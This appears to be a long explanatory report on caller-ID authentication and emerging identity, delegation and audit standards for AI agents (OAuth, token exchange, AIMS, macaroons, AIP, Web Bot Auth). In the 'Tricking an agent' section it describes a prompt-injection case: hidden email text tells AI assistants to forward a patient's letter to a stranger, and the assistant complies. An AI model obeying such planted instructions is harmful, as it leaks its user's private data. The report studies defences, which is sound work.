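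This leniency is harder to excuse because the Governance Authority had reported in 2024 that many providers were signing improperly. The FCC thought the Authority relied too much on formal complaints and might be "too forgiving". The FCC also asked whether a lack of resources or a fear of being sued had held it back.

The Industry Traceback Group found that a small number of providers kept signing calls after their certificates were revoked. A carrier that doesn't check for revocation will accept these signatures, just as a browser that skips the check will accept a revoked web certificate.

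### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

The existing rules already require every provider to know its "upstream provider", the company that hands it calls. But they ask only for reasonable steps against "a high volume of illegal traffic", and leave each provider to choose them. The FCC proposed to require effective measures against all illegal calls, with a minimum set of checks. Before accepting calls from a new company, a provider would have to:

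- collect its legal name, a real business address, payment details, and the identities of its managers and of anyone who owns 10% or more;
- check its registration, its signing token and any record of enforcement against it;
- speak to one of its principals, and look for warning signs such as stock photographs of supposed staff or similarities to a company that others have cut off;
- monitor its calls afterwards, and stop serving it if the evidence reasonably suggests that it is passing on illegal ones.

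The FCC argues that checking providers thoroughly is more practical than checking callers to the same standard. Its database listed 10,872 voice providers in April 2026, while the country had 471 million telephone connections. A determined fraudster could still pass some of these checks. For example, the FCC asks whether providers should consult business databases such as Dun & Bradstreet's, where Carroll had listed a street address that didn't exist.

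The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants for tokens in much the same way, and apply some of the checks to CAs. It would also regularly receive information from the Industry Traceback Group and from companies that analyse calls, and report to the FCC every quarter on its enforcement.

For an A, the FCC proposed two acceptable ways to link a customer with a number. Either the signing provider assigned the number itself, or the customer presents a delegate certificate from the provider that did. If a call centre makes calls for a bank, for example, the bank's telephone company could issue a certificate for the bank's number, and the call centre would show it to the provider that places its calls. That provider would then have evidence about this particular number, whereas Lingo had only a general promise. The FCC asked how widely the industry already used such certificates and whether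 to require providers to accept them.

Resellers and other companies that serve callers directly would have to choose the attestation level themselves. This would give the decision to the company that knows the caller, but the FCC recognises that the provider placing the call might have to sign an A-level attestation that it cannot check.

Other proposals deal with missing signatures. One would bar providers from deliberately sending a call over an older network when an internet route was available. Another would require them to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over the internet, except emergency calls and calls from abroad arriving at a gateway. A third would require all intermediate carriers within the country to sign calls that come to them from older networks, which they could do only at C. The FCC asks whether blocking would encourage bad providers to give up internet connections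 and deliver their calls only through older networks. The ban on deliberate rerouting is meant to prevent this, but enforcing it would require proof of intent, and a carrier could say it had merely chosen the cheapest route.

The requirements for checking upstream providers would take effect no earlier than 12 months after a final order is published, so even an order published in December 2026 would not bind anyone until December 2027 at the earliest.

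### The actions of November 2026

In the meantime the FCC has relied mainly on a different power, removing companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database. Providers must be listed there, and other providers may not accept calls from a company that isn't. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies for ignoring repeated traceback requests, and gave other providers two days to stop accepting their calls. Ignoring a request is much easier to prove than a dishonest attestation. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. The FCC has been far more active than the Governance Authority, though we can't tell from the total how many of the companies had carried illegal calls.

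Six days later the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American telephone numbers. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, describes the vote as part of a campaign against robocalls and Chinese espionage. In December 2025 the FCC had asked how to restrict number access for companies on its list of security risks, which includes subsidiaries of all three companies. "Direct access" means getting numbers from the national administrator instead of through another provider, so the effect on robocalls will depend partly on how closely the FCC controls resale.

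## From shared passwords to tokens that name both user and agent, 2007–2026

A signed phone call has no field to show that a call centre is calling on behalf of a bank. For years, web services have had a way to record that one party is acting for another, and most proposals for identifying AI agents build on it.

OAuth began as an answer to password sharing. In the mid-2000s, a new social network would often ask a user for her email password so it could log in as her and copy her address book to find her friends. She had no way to share only the address book, so the site could also read her mail or send messages in her name. If the site stored her password, anyone who broke in and stole it could get into her email too. To shut the site out, she had to change her password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

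Web developers published the first version of OAuth in 2007 so that people could grant limited access without sharing a password. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, and most services now use it.

### How Ana lends out her calendar

Before the assistant asks the clinic for a new slot, it needs to know when Ana is free on Thursday and Friday. If her calendar provider supports OAuth, the assistant can get access as follows:

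1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the provider's authorization server, the computer that issues tokens, with a request to read her calendar.
2. Ana signs in on the provider's own page.
3. The page tells her which application is asking and what it wants to do, and she agrees.
4. The server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code that works once and expires quickly.
5. The assistant sends the code straight to the server, proves its own identity, and receives an access token for the calendar.

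The code keeps the token out of Ana's browser, where it could end up in the history or a log. A thief who copied the code would still have to pass the identity check in step 5.

The request in step 1 contains one or more scopes, which are labels for permissions, such as "calendar.read". Ana can grant only the scopes that the provider has defined, and the narrowest might cover the whole calendar. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application send a structured description instead, which could limit the permission to two afternoons or a payment of 40 euros.

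Most access tokens are bearer tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash because a thief can use them. The remedy is to tie the token to a key. In a method called DPoP, the assistant creates a key pair and the server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the assistant uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the address it is contacting and the time. Someone who steals only the token cannot produce that signature. In September 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group discussed another method, which would sign parts of the web request itself. Neither method helps if the thief has taken over the machine that holds the key.

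### When the record shows only Ana

OAuth tokens usually identify the application as well as the user, but an agent often uses credentials that a service issued to another application. An agent on Ana's laptop can use her browser's logged-in session or the token her calendar app holds. With the calendar app's token, the provider's log would read "Ana, calendar app" for both the agent's requests and her own. If a week of appointments disappeared, she could not show from the log that the agent had deleted them.

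Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards institute, warn in their August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that handing personal and work credentials to agents has "quickly become a common pattern", though they give no figures. They are most concerned about payments and health information, where a record may be needed to prove that someone acted if they deny it. They also criticise the long-lived keys that developers give agents for convenience. These keys don't show who is using them, and developers often leave them in configuration files and logs.

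Fisher and Galluzzo think a company can solve much of this for its own agents with existing standards. Consumer agents are harder, because the clinic does not control Ana's assistant. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user. NIST's own project on agent identity has collected public comments and plans to publish guidance.

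Many services will accept only ordinary logins for years to come, as Ryan Hurst, who has long written about machine identity, concedes in *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads*. He wants operators to treat an agent's use of such a login as impersonation that they must control and record. But the user still could not cut off the agent's access without changing her password. Hurst says he has no good answer, and in this respect users are no better off than they were before OAuth.

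### A token with two names

In 2020 the IETF published RFC 8693, a standard for token exchange, in which an application gives an authorization server one or two tokens and receives a new one. A "subject token" represents the person on whose behalf the application is asking, and an "actor token" represents whoever will act for that person. If the application sends only a subject token, the new token typically names just the person, which is called impersonation. If it sends both, the server can name both parties in the new token.

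Suppose the clinic runs such a server. The assistant sends it a token that it received when Ana signed in to the clinic's site, along with a token from the operator that identifies the assistant. Decoded, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.clinic.example",
  "aud": "https://appointments.clinic.example",
  "sub": "ana-20417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/7f3a"
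  },
  "scope": "appointments.read appointments.move",
  "iat": 1796032800,
  "exp": 1796033400
}
```

The "iss" (issuer) field is the clinic's login server, and "aud" (audience) is the one service that should accept the token. The outer "sub" (subject) is Ana's account, and "act" (actor) identifies the assistant. The token is valid from 10:00 to 10:10 universal time on 30 November 2026.

The clinic's log can now read "moved by this assistant, for Ana". But the token's scope lets the assistant move any of her appointments to any time, so it doesn't specify Thursday afternoon or the right branch.

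Under RFC 8693, the server decides whether this assistant may act for this patient. Ana's own token can include a field, "may_act", that identifies who may act for her. Without that field, the server needs some other record of her consent, because a genuine token for each party doesn't prove that she authorized the assistant.

### Proposals written for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, should have an identifier linked to information about that instance. The identifier could help the clinic find out what it was dealing with and whom to contact if the agent malfunctioned, but it would not show that Ana had sent the agent.

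Chan also worked on the January 2025 proposal by South and colleagues, which supplies that connection with three tokens:

- The service where Ana logs in signs a user ID token, of the kind that "sign in with" buttons already use.
- An agent-ID token identifies the assistant, and can describe limits such as being unable to process video.
- Ana signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes. It sets out what the assistant may do and when the permission expires, and can give an address for checking whether she has revoked it.

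Ana's signature would be better evidence than the operator's word if she controls the key. Few people manage signing keys, so an operator might offer to keep hers, and could then sign anything in her name. South and colleagues also consider packaging the information as "verifiable credentials", which would let Ana reveal only the details each service needs, but they note that the ordinary login standards have better-tested support for renewing and revoking tokens.

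In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, published a broader assessment, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). It found that OAuth works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and its user is present, but may fall short when the agent crosses between organisations or keeps running long after the user has left. An agent in a team's chat channel is also difficult because its users may have different permissions, and no widely used protocol deals with that. Agents that operate a web page by looking at the screen and clicking bypass these controls because they never request a token.

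*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives more technical detail. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. The paper describes a model called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, and proposes no new protocols. It treats an agent as a "workload", the industry's word for software running for a specific purpose, such as the process that emails a shop's receipts.

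Companies already identify such processes with a system called SPIFFE, which gives each one a name like spiffe://assistant.example/booking. The system checks facts such as which machine the process is running on before it issues a short-lived credential for that name, and it renews the credential automatically. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending the approach to more kinds of systems.

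Under AIMS, the assistant would prove its own identity with a workload credential and get Ana's permission through OAuth. The resulting token identifies Ana in the "sub" field and the assistant in "client_id". The software around the language model attaches the credentials, and the model must never see them, so that someone who tricks it cannot get it to reveal a key. Logs must record the agent, the user, the resource, the action and the decision.

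AIMS also lets services subscribe to notices that a session has ended or a risk has increased. If Ana cancelled her permission, the clinic could learn of it this way, but subscribing is optional. A clinic that didn't subscribe would have to rely on the token expiring soon, much as browsers now rely on short-lived certificates.

### A server process or a representative?

Hurst thinks "workload" is the wrong model for agents. He argues that workload identity suits a closed system, where the owner knows in advance which program needs to contact which. An agent investigating a fault may need to use systems that nobody listed beforehand. Hurst compares the agent to a consultant who has the chief executive's authority within agreed limits and must ask before going beyond them. The necessary methods, such as delegation, consent and extra approval for unusual steps, come from identity systems built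 for people.

The case for treating agents as workloads is mostly practical. Agents are programs that start and stop by the thousand, and people cannot issue credentials to each one by hand. Companies already have working tools that do this automatically, and Kasselman and colleagues fear that designers who start afresh will produce incompatible systems. Yaron Sheffer, who co-wrote several WIMSE drafts, supported their approach on the group's mailing list in June 2026. In the same discussion, Bu (2026) favoured separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses credentials, so that narrow rules would still bind the credential-using part if someone misled the planning part.

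The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hurst accepts that workload identity is reasonable for short, well-defined tasks, and he wants proof of which code is running as a foundation for delegation. AIMS doesn't treat a workload's identity as permission to act for Ana. WIMSE's charter, which appears in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, excludes defining personal identities, so Ana's identity has to come from elsewhere. A workload credential plus an OAuth token seems enough for moving one appointment.

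An instruction such as "sort out my insurance claim" is hard to translate into permissions because nobody can list at the start all the ones the agent will need. Kasselman and colleagues leave this problem out of their draft, and Hurst considers it the hardest unsolved engineering problem in the field. He would like a system to judge whether each new request serves the user's goal, but he thinks only another language model could do that, and it might make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it was checking. Until there is a better method, he would have a person approve unexpected steps.

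### The software or the running copy

A platform may run a million assistants under one OAuth client identifier. If Ana's assistant and a stranger's both contacted the clinic, their tokens would carry the same identifier. The clinic could not tell from it which assistant had made a suspicious request, and could not block one without blocking the other.

In *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, McGuinness (2026) proposes identifying the running copy of an agent, or instance. The token would carry the instance's identifier in "act" when the instance works for a user, and would be tied to a key that only that instance holds. The platform could also supply information about the model and the environment in which it runs. In *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients*, he argues that investigators need to know which instance acted, with which key and on whose authority.

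Identifying instances reduces privacy. Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent will let different services link one person's activities. If Ana's assistant kept the same identifier for years, a pharmacy, a landlord and the clinic could compare records and conclude that they shared a customer, even if no token contained her name. An operator could use a new instance identifier for each errand and keep the list that connects them, but this has the same trade-off as SHAKEN's "origid" codes.

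Engineers have not settled what "workload" covers. WIMSE's charter defines it as a running instance, while the group's architecture draft says it may comprise several instances. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the related confusion over client identifiers in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026.

None of the proposals written specifically for agents was a finished standard by then. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it, but may still change it heavily or abandon it.

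| Proposal | Where the user appears | Where the agent appears | Status at IETF 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | "sub" | "act" | Published standard, not specific to agents |
| South and colleagues | User ID token | Agent-ID token | Research proposal |
| AIMS | "sub" | "client_id" | Working-group draft |
| McGuinness | "sub" | "act", for one running instance | Individual draft |

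By early September, WIMSE had adopted the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The draft depends on other unfinished work. According to IETF notes from July, the group was still revising its format for workload credentials, although its timetable had called for a token standard by March 2025. The November meeting also included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do for people. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions, so work on a standard there had barely begun.

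### What the issuer knows about Ana

Lingo signed thousands of calls at level A because its customer said it had the right to use the numbers. Tokens can fail in the same way. A valid signature shows that the issuer put Ana's identifier in "sub", but the issuer may have had little reason to believe it was dealing with Ana.

The clinic is in the strongest position when it issues the token itself. It has met Ana and has her patient record, much as a telephone company knows which customer it gave a number to. It still relies on her login being secure, which is one reason Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys or other methods that resist phishing.

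The evidence may be much weaker when another company vouches for Ana. South and colleagues would allow a delegation to be based on an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account within an organisation. An email provider may know only that somebody chose the address and has the password. If a stranger opened an account in Ana's name, the provider would sign a genuine user ID token for it, and the stranger could sign a delegation token that passed every check. To catch this, the clinic would need to have already linked Ana's own account to her patient record. A login token can include details of how the user signed in, but the issuer fills in those fields itself, just as a telephone provider chooses its own attestation level.

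These proposals therefore suit an employer's agents better than Ana's. An employer knows its staff, and the providers whose services it buys can agree to trust its login system. AIMS relies on a similar arrangement when an agent needs access across organisations. When a personal assistant contacts a clinic for the first time, there may be no issuer that both sides trust and that knows the patient.

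The issuer may know just as little about the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, originally had no authentication. It later adopted OAuth, along with dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a server and receive credentials. South calls this a critical flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The server can recognize a returning program but cannot identify who runs it.

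A newer method identifies a program by a web address that hosts a description of it. This links the agent to a domain, much as a domain-validated certificate does for a website, and offers no more protection against lookalike addresses than the certificate does.

### Approving by reflex

All these systems eventually depend on Ana's approval. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation predicts that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread, which would encourage the reflexive approval that Meta's executives described. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password keeps sending login prompts to their phone until they tap "approve". The comparison is plausible, but NIST offers no measurements of how people respond to requests from agents. The record of an approval would not show whether the user had considered the request carefully.

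One reply is to ask Ana less often. South and colleagues suggest that she could describe her limits in ordinary language and let a language model turn them into formal rules for her to check. Conventional software would enforce the rules, and the assistant would ask her only about requests they did not cover. This works better for limits on what the agent can access, such as letting it see appointments but not test results, than for limits on the purpose of a task. South and colleagues leave open how reliably a model would translate the instructions, and Ana might approve the rules as carelessly as the individual requests.

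Fisher and Galluzzo mention another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole task. Ana might agree once to move her appointment to Thursday or Friday afternoon, at the same branch, for no more than 40 euros. The assistant would come back to her only if the clinic had nothing suitable.

Kasselman and colleagues are more concerned with who asks the question. They say that a "yes" Ana taps in the assistant's own window must not count as authorization by itself. The authorization server should confirm the request with her separately, perhaps through a notification on her phone. The clinic would then have evidence that didn't depend entirely on the operator's account of what she said. But this would not make her read more carefully, and it could add another prompt. The existing protocol for such notifications also works poorly when an agent needs an answer halfway through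 a task.

An agent that asks its user fewer questions generally needs broader permissions. South's paper notes that approving a flexible agent's actions in advance conflicts with the principle of giving software only the access it needs. A flight plan for one appointment can be narrow because Ana knows the likely choices. For the insurance claim, she would have to grant wide access at the start or keep answering questions as the work went on.

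## Passing authority to other agents, and agents that are tricked, 2025–2026

Wide permission is riskier when an agent can pass it on. Ana's assistant might hand the rebooking to an agent run by a medical booking company, and that agent might call a third agent to pay the deposit. The clinic would then receive a payment request from software Ana has never heard of.

The simplest way to make such a chain work is for each agent to give the next one its own token, but the payment agent could then do everything Ana's assistant can, including reading her other appointments. A safer rule, called attenuation, lets an agent narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it.

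Suppose it is Monday morning, the clinic has Ana's card on file, and she lets her assistant spend up to 40 euros there until Friday evening:

| Holder | What it may do at this clinic | Spending limit | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant | See and move her appointments, pay a deposit | 40 euros | Friday 18:00 |
| Booking agent | Move Tuesday's appointment to Thursday or Friday afternoon, pay a deposit | 40 euros | Monday 18:00 |
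| Payment agent | Pay a deposit | 40 euros | Monday 10:20 |

An agent can get a narrower token by asking an authorization server for one, as in token exchange, but the server then has to be available at every step. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft from the IETF, notes that often only the issuer enforces the rule that a later agent cannot have more authority than an earlier one. The clinic therefore could not confirm from the token itself that the issuer had enforced the rule.

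### How a token can get narrower but not wider

A macaroon, a kind of token that dates from 2014, lets its holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. It uses a keyed hash, which is calculated from a text and a secret key together, so nobody can produce the right result without the key. The result for each restriction becomes the key for the next one:

s₀ = H(K, token number)

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

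H is the keyed hash, K is a secret that only the clinic knows, and cᵢ is the restriction added at step i. For Ana's errand the chain would be:

```
s0 = H(K,  "token 5512, Ana's appointments")
s1 = H(s0, "at most 40 euros, until Friday 18:00")
s2 = H(s1, "only Tuesday's appointment, until Monday 18:00")
s3 = H(s2, "only pay a deposit, until Monday 10:20")
```

The clinic calculates s0 and s1, and gives the assistant the token number, the first restriction and s1. The assistant adds the second restriction, calculates s2, and passes everything except s1 to the booking agent, which does the same for the payment agent. When the payment agent presents the token, the clinic repeats the whole calculation from K. If the result matches s3, the clinic checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

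The payment agent cannot delete the last restriction, because it would then have to present s2, which it never received and cannot work out from s3. It also cannot change the first restriction from 40 euros to 400. It could add a new restriction of "at most 400 euros", but the limit of 40 would still apply.

A macaroon's hashes don't show who added which restriction, and a thief can use a plain macaroon like any other bearer token. Prakash (2026) also points out in *AIP* that anyone who can check a macaroon can forge one, since checking requires K. That doesn't matter if only the clinic checks them, but if the clinic shared K with a pharmacy and a laboratory, either could create tokens for Ana's appointments.

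A newer format called Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead. The clinic signs the first block of restrictions along with a fresh public key, and gives the assistant the matching private key. The assistant signs the next block with that private key and includes another fresh public key, and so on down the chain. Anyone with the clinic's ordinary public key can check the chain and confirm that the clinic started it.

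In either format, the spending limit applies to each token, not to the total. If the booking agent got no reply from one payment agent and tried a second, each would hold a valid token for 40 euros, and together they could charge Ana 80. If three agents each passed the permission to three more, the nine at the end could spend 360 euros without breaking any restriction. The clinic could prevent this by keeping a running total for token 5512. With several sellers, somebody would have to keep a total across all of them.

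### The Agent Identity Protocol

Sunil Prakash of the Indian School of Business built the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) on top of Biscuit. AIP adds rules, missing from Biscuit, for finding an agent's public key and for sending a token in a particular kind of request. A long-lived agent gets a name based on a web domain, where anyone can look up its key, while a temporary agent uses its key as its name.

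AIP has a compact token for a single step and a longer one for chains. In a chain, the first block sets the limits, including how many times agents may delegate (three by default). Each agent that delegates then adds a signed block that identifies the next agent, narrows the permission and gives a reason. The last agent may add a block reporting the result and the cost, but this is only its own account unless someone else signs it too. In one of Prakash's examples, a budget of $5 shrinks to 50 cents and then to 10 cents, and the last agent reports spending 3 cents.

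AIP added very little delay. A chain with five delegations took up less than 2.5 kilobytes, and software checked it in under a millisecond. Prakash timed ten runs in which one agent passed a job to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2,749, or less than a tenth of one percent. In a separate test of web requests on a single computer, it added less than a quarter of a millisecond. These figures cover the cryptography but not the time needed to fetch keys over a real network.

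Prakash then tried six kinds of attack, each 100 times, on AIP and on ordinary signed tokens:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
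| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but as evidence this is closer to six results, because software that makes the same check 100 times will usually give the same answer each time. The ordinary tokens failed twice because they have no field for the number of delegations or the reason. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, since an agent can write anything in the field.

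AIP leaves open whether the clinic should trust the start of the chain. If the operator of Ana's assistant issued the first token, the clinic can confirm that each later agent narrowed the permission, but it has only the operator's word that Ana gave any permission.

### Cancelling one link

If Ana stops trusting the booking company, she needs to cancel its permission without disabling her own assistant. AIP offers little help because it relies on tokens expiring in less than an hour. An agent's published details can point to a list of revoked keys, but neither version of Prakash's software checks that list. An hour is a reasonable limit for reading a calendar, but a payment agent could charge a card before its token expires.

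A system called VERA deals with cancellation more directly. It treats delegations as a graph in which each link can be revoked separately, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey published in November (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authority to it remains valid.

Suppose Ana's calendar agent had also authorized the booking agent. If she cancelled only the authorization from her assistant, the booking agent would keep its access through the calendar agent. She would want that if she had just finished one errand. But if she no longer trusted the company, she would have to cancel every authorization that led to it, and she might not know them all.

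The clinic would also need to know the current state of the graph, which a signed token cannot provide. Inside one company, a central server could track all the links, but Ana's errand involves at least three companies, and each might know only about the delegations it made or received. Zhou and Zhang therefore include both coordination and the revocation rules in VERA's main requirements.

Revoking an agent's authority quickly may still not stop everything it has started. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after the first agent has changed its plan, and that copied data can remain available after the right to read the original has ended. An agent that is unsure whether a payment went through may also try again. A clinic that wants to honour a cancellation therefore has to look for queued requests as well as reject new ones.

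### Tricking an agent that has permission

All of Prakash's attacks were attempts to misuse or alter a token. An attacker may find it easier to mislead the agent that holds the token.

Suppose Ana's assistant can read and send her email so that it can find and answer the clinic's letters. A stranger sends her a message that includes, in white text on a white background, an instruction for AI assistants to confirm the booking by forwarding the patient's latest letter to a certain address. The assistant treats this as part of its job and forwards the letter. Its operator is genuine, Ana did allow it to send email, and the log correctly reads "sent by this assistant, for Ana".

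This is called prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in a page, message or document that the agent will read. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Zhou and Zhang contrast this with conventional distributed software, in which programmers decide in advance which component may call which and keep the program's logic separate from untrusted data. Developers can train a model to follow planted instructions less often, but training doesn't give the clinic a guarantee comparable to a signature's.

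The underlying problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite them. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used authority from one source to carry out a request from another.

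Neither web certificates nor caller ID had a close equivalent to this problem. A hacked website can still present a valid certificate, but the attacker first has to break into the site. In Ana's case, nobody has broken into anything or stolen a key.

Attenuation limits the damage a tricked agent can do. If the payment agent reads a planted instruction, the worst it can do with its token is charge Ana's card up to the limit, at her own clinic, before 10:20. It cannot forward her letters because it has no access to them. The assistant itself is harder to protect, since reading strangers' messages and sending replies are both part of its job.

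Zhou and Zhang therefore want systems to distinguish information that may influence an agent from information that may give it permission. The clinic's website could tell the assistant which afternoons are free, and a trusted directory could supply the clinic's email address. Neither should be able to authorize sending Ana's letter to somebody new. Several of the research systems they survey try to enforce this with software outside the model:

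- Conseca works out the rules for a task from sources designated as trusted, so a stranger's message should have no say in them.
- ToolFence checks where sensitive values in a request came from. It could block an email whose recipient's address appeared only in an untrusted message.
- SUDP keeps the user's credentials with a separate custodian. The user approves a standard description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches it.

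Each depends on somebody preparing correctly. ToolFence, for example, needs rules listing the acceptable sources for each value, and a rule that accepted everything in Ana's inbox would let the attacker's address through. SUDP protects her only if she reads the description before she approves it. All three work mainly on the agent's side, so the clinic might not know whether an agent had such protection.

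### "Intent, not identity"

Prompt injection has led some people to argue that the industry is working on the wrong problem. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer now being built for agents will let a website identify who is knocking but not decide "whether to open the door". The login company Auth0 similarly says that identity systems have focused for 20 years on who someone is and what they can do, and that agents need permissions that change with the job. An agent that summarises one email, for instance, should not have access to the whole mailbox.

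In support, Auth0 cites a figure that 97% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls. The figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of organisations without such breaches that also lacked proper controls. If that share were 95%, the controls would seem to make little difference. Auth0 also sells authorization software, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

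The argument is right that knowing an agent's identity would not have protected Ana's letter, but checking her intent is much harder than checking a signature. The clinic sees only the request, and it learns her purpose from the agent, which may have been tricked. If the operator uses a second model to judge whether each action fits the task, an attacker can try to mislead that model too. Auth0's mailbox example is an argument for narrower permissions, which a service can enforce without knowing anyone's intent.

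Identifying agents also helps after something has gone wrong. Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to do it, at least when agents do something more consequential than summarising a document. If an agent discloses confidential information or buys something its user told it not to buy, someone has to work out which companies were involved and what each was allowed to do. Experience with caller ID supports her view, since signatures at least showed who had vouched for Lingo's false numbers. A clinic that knew who operated each agent could also limit or block an operator whose agents kept causing trouble.

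After a prompt injection, however, the signed request identifies Ana's assistant but not the stranger who wrote the message that tricked it. To find the stranger, an investigator would need to know what the assistant had read before it acted.

### Keeping records for a later investigation

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the Fraunhofer research institute SIT want agents, and the services they use, to keep such records in a common form. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without records that connect the three agents, the user cannot tell which one made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

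The draft proposes four types of record, linked by a shared identifier. For Ana's errand they might contain:

| Type of record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Ana's instruction, the assistant's replies, and her approval of the 40 euros |
| Delegation | The assistant's grant of authority to the booking agent, with its limits and expiry |
| Authorization transition | Each change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or a cancellation |
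| Action | The new appointment and the charge to her card, recorded where they took effect |

Each party would record its own part. The clinic would log the request it received, so an investigator could compare that with the agent's account. For important actions, the parties could also enter the records in an append-only public log, much as CAs do with certificates. The log would show if somebody later changed a record, but not whether the original was true.

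The draft's sample records show how an investigator might use them. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, with the same shared identifier, the user approves permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. In a third, the agent gives a subagent permission to send email, although the only permission shown for the agent is for the calendar. The samples are placeholders and were probably not meant to be read as one sequence. With a real set like this, an investigator could ask why the agent acted before the recorded approval and how it passed on a permission it is not shown to have, but the records would not have prevented either act.

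Kühlewind and Birkholz exclude such real-time enforcement from their proposal. They also acknowledge that the proposal cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, if all the parties collude, or if the problem is the model's values.

The IETF has been slow to take up the work. Kühlewind's request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), dates from May, and the IETF declined it on 6 July. The session eventually took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda gave 15 minutes to examples from consumers, cloud computing and recordings of speech and text, and 30 minutes to open discussion of what a working group should cover. It also listed five related efforts, so any new group would have to avoid repeating their work. Such a session does not itself create a working group, though it can lead to one.

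Privacy may be the hardest part of the proposal. The shared identifier that lets an investigator follow Ana's errand from one company to the next could let the companies follow it too. Even without the content, the records passed between them could reveal roughly how large the job was and which agents worked on it earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Either would make it harder for the clinic to investigate a problem by itself.

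The content is more sensitive still because, as Flanagan warned, instructions to an agent can reveal things like a medical condition. The draft would therefore allow the public log to hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. But an investigator looking for a planted instruction needs the text. If the operator kept the only copy and deleted it, the investigator could use the hash to prove that a conversation had existed, but not to find out what the stranger had written.

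## Signing an agent's web requests, 2025–2026

The clinic has to know whose agent made the request before it can ask anyone for records. Websites have mostly relied on two clues that aren't good evidence of this.

The first is the user-agent, a line of text in which a program describes itself, for example as Chrome on Windows. A program can send any text here, just as an internet phone can put any number in the "From" field. Cloudflare pointed out in May 2025 that agents often send Chrome's text because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated browsers. This is sometimes innocent, because a site may display its pages properly only for a browser it recognises.

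The second clue is the network address the request comes from. An operator can publish a list of its addresses, but agents often run on rented cloud computers, where several companies may share an address and the addresses change. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. The operator could also agree on a password with each site, but Ana's assistant may need to visit a site its operator has never heard of.

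### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature on each request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol in a draft for the IETF. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare and Sandor Major for Google. Under their rules, the assistant's request to move Ana's appointment could look like this, with line breaks added and the long values shortened:

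```
POST /appointments/8841/move HTTP/1.1
Host: appointments.clinic.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:Xb3v...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796033100; expires=1796033160;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k7Tq...:

{"new_time": "2026-12-03T15:00", "deposit_eur": 40}
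```

The protocol uses three headers:

- "Signature-Agent" gives the domain where the operator publishes its public keys.
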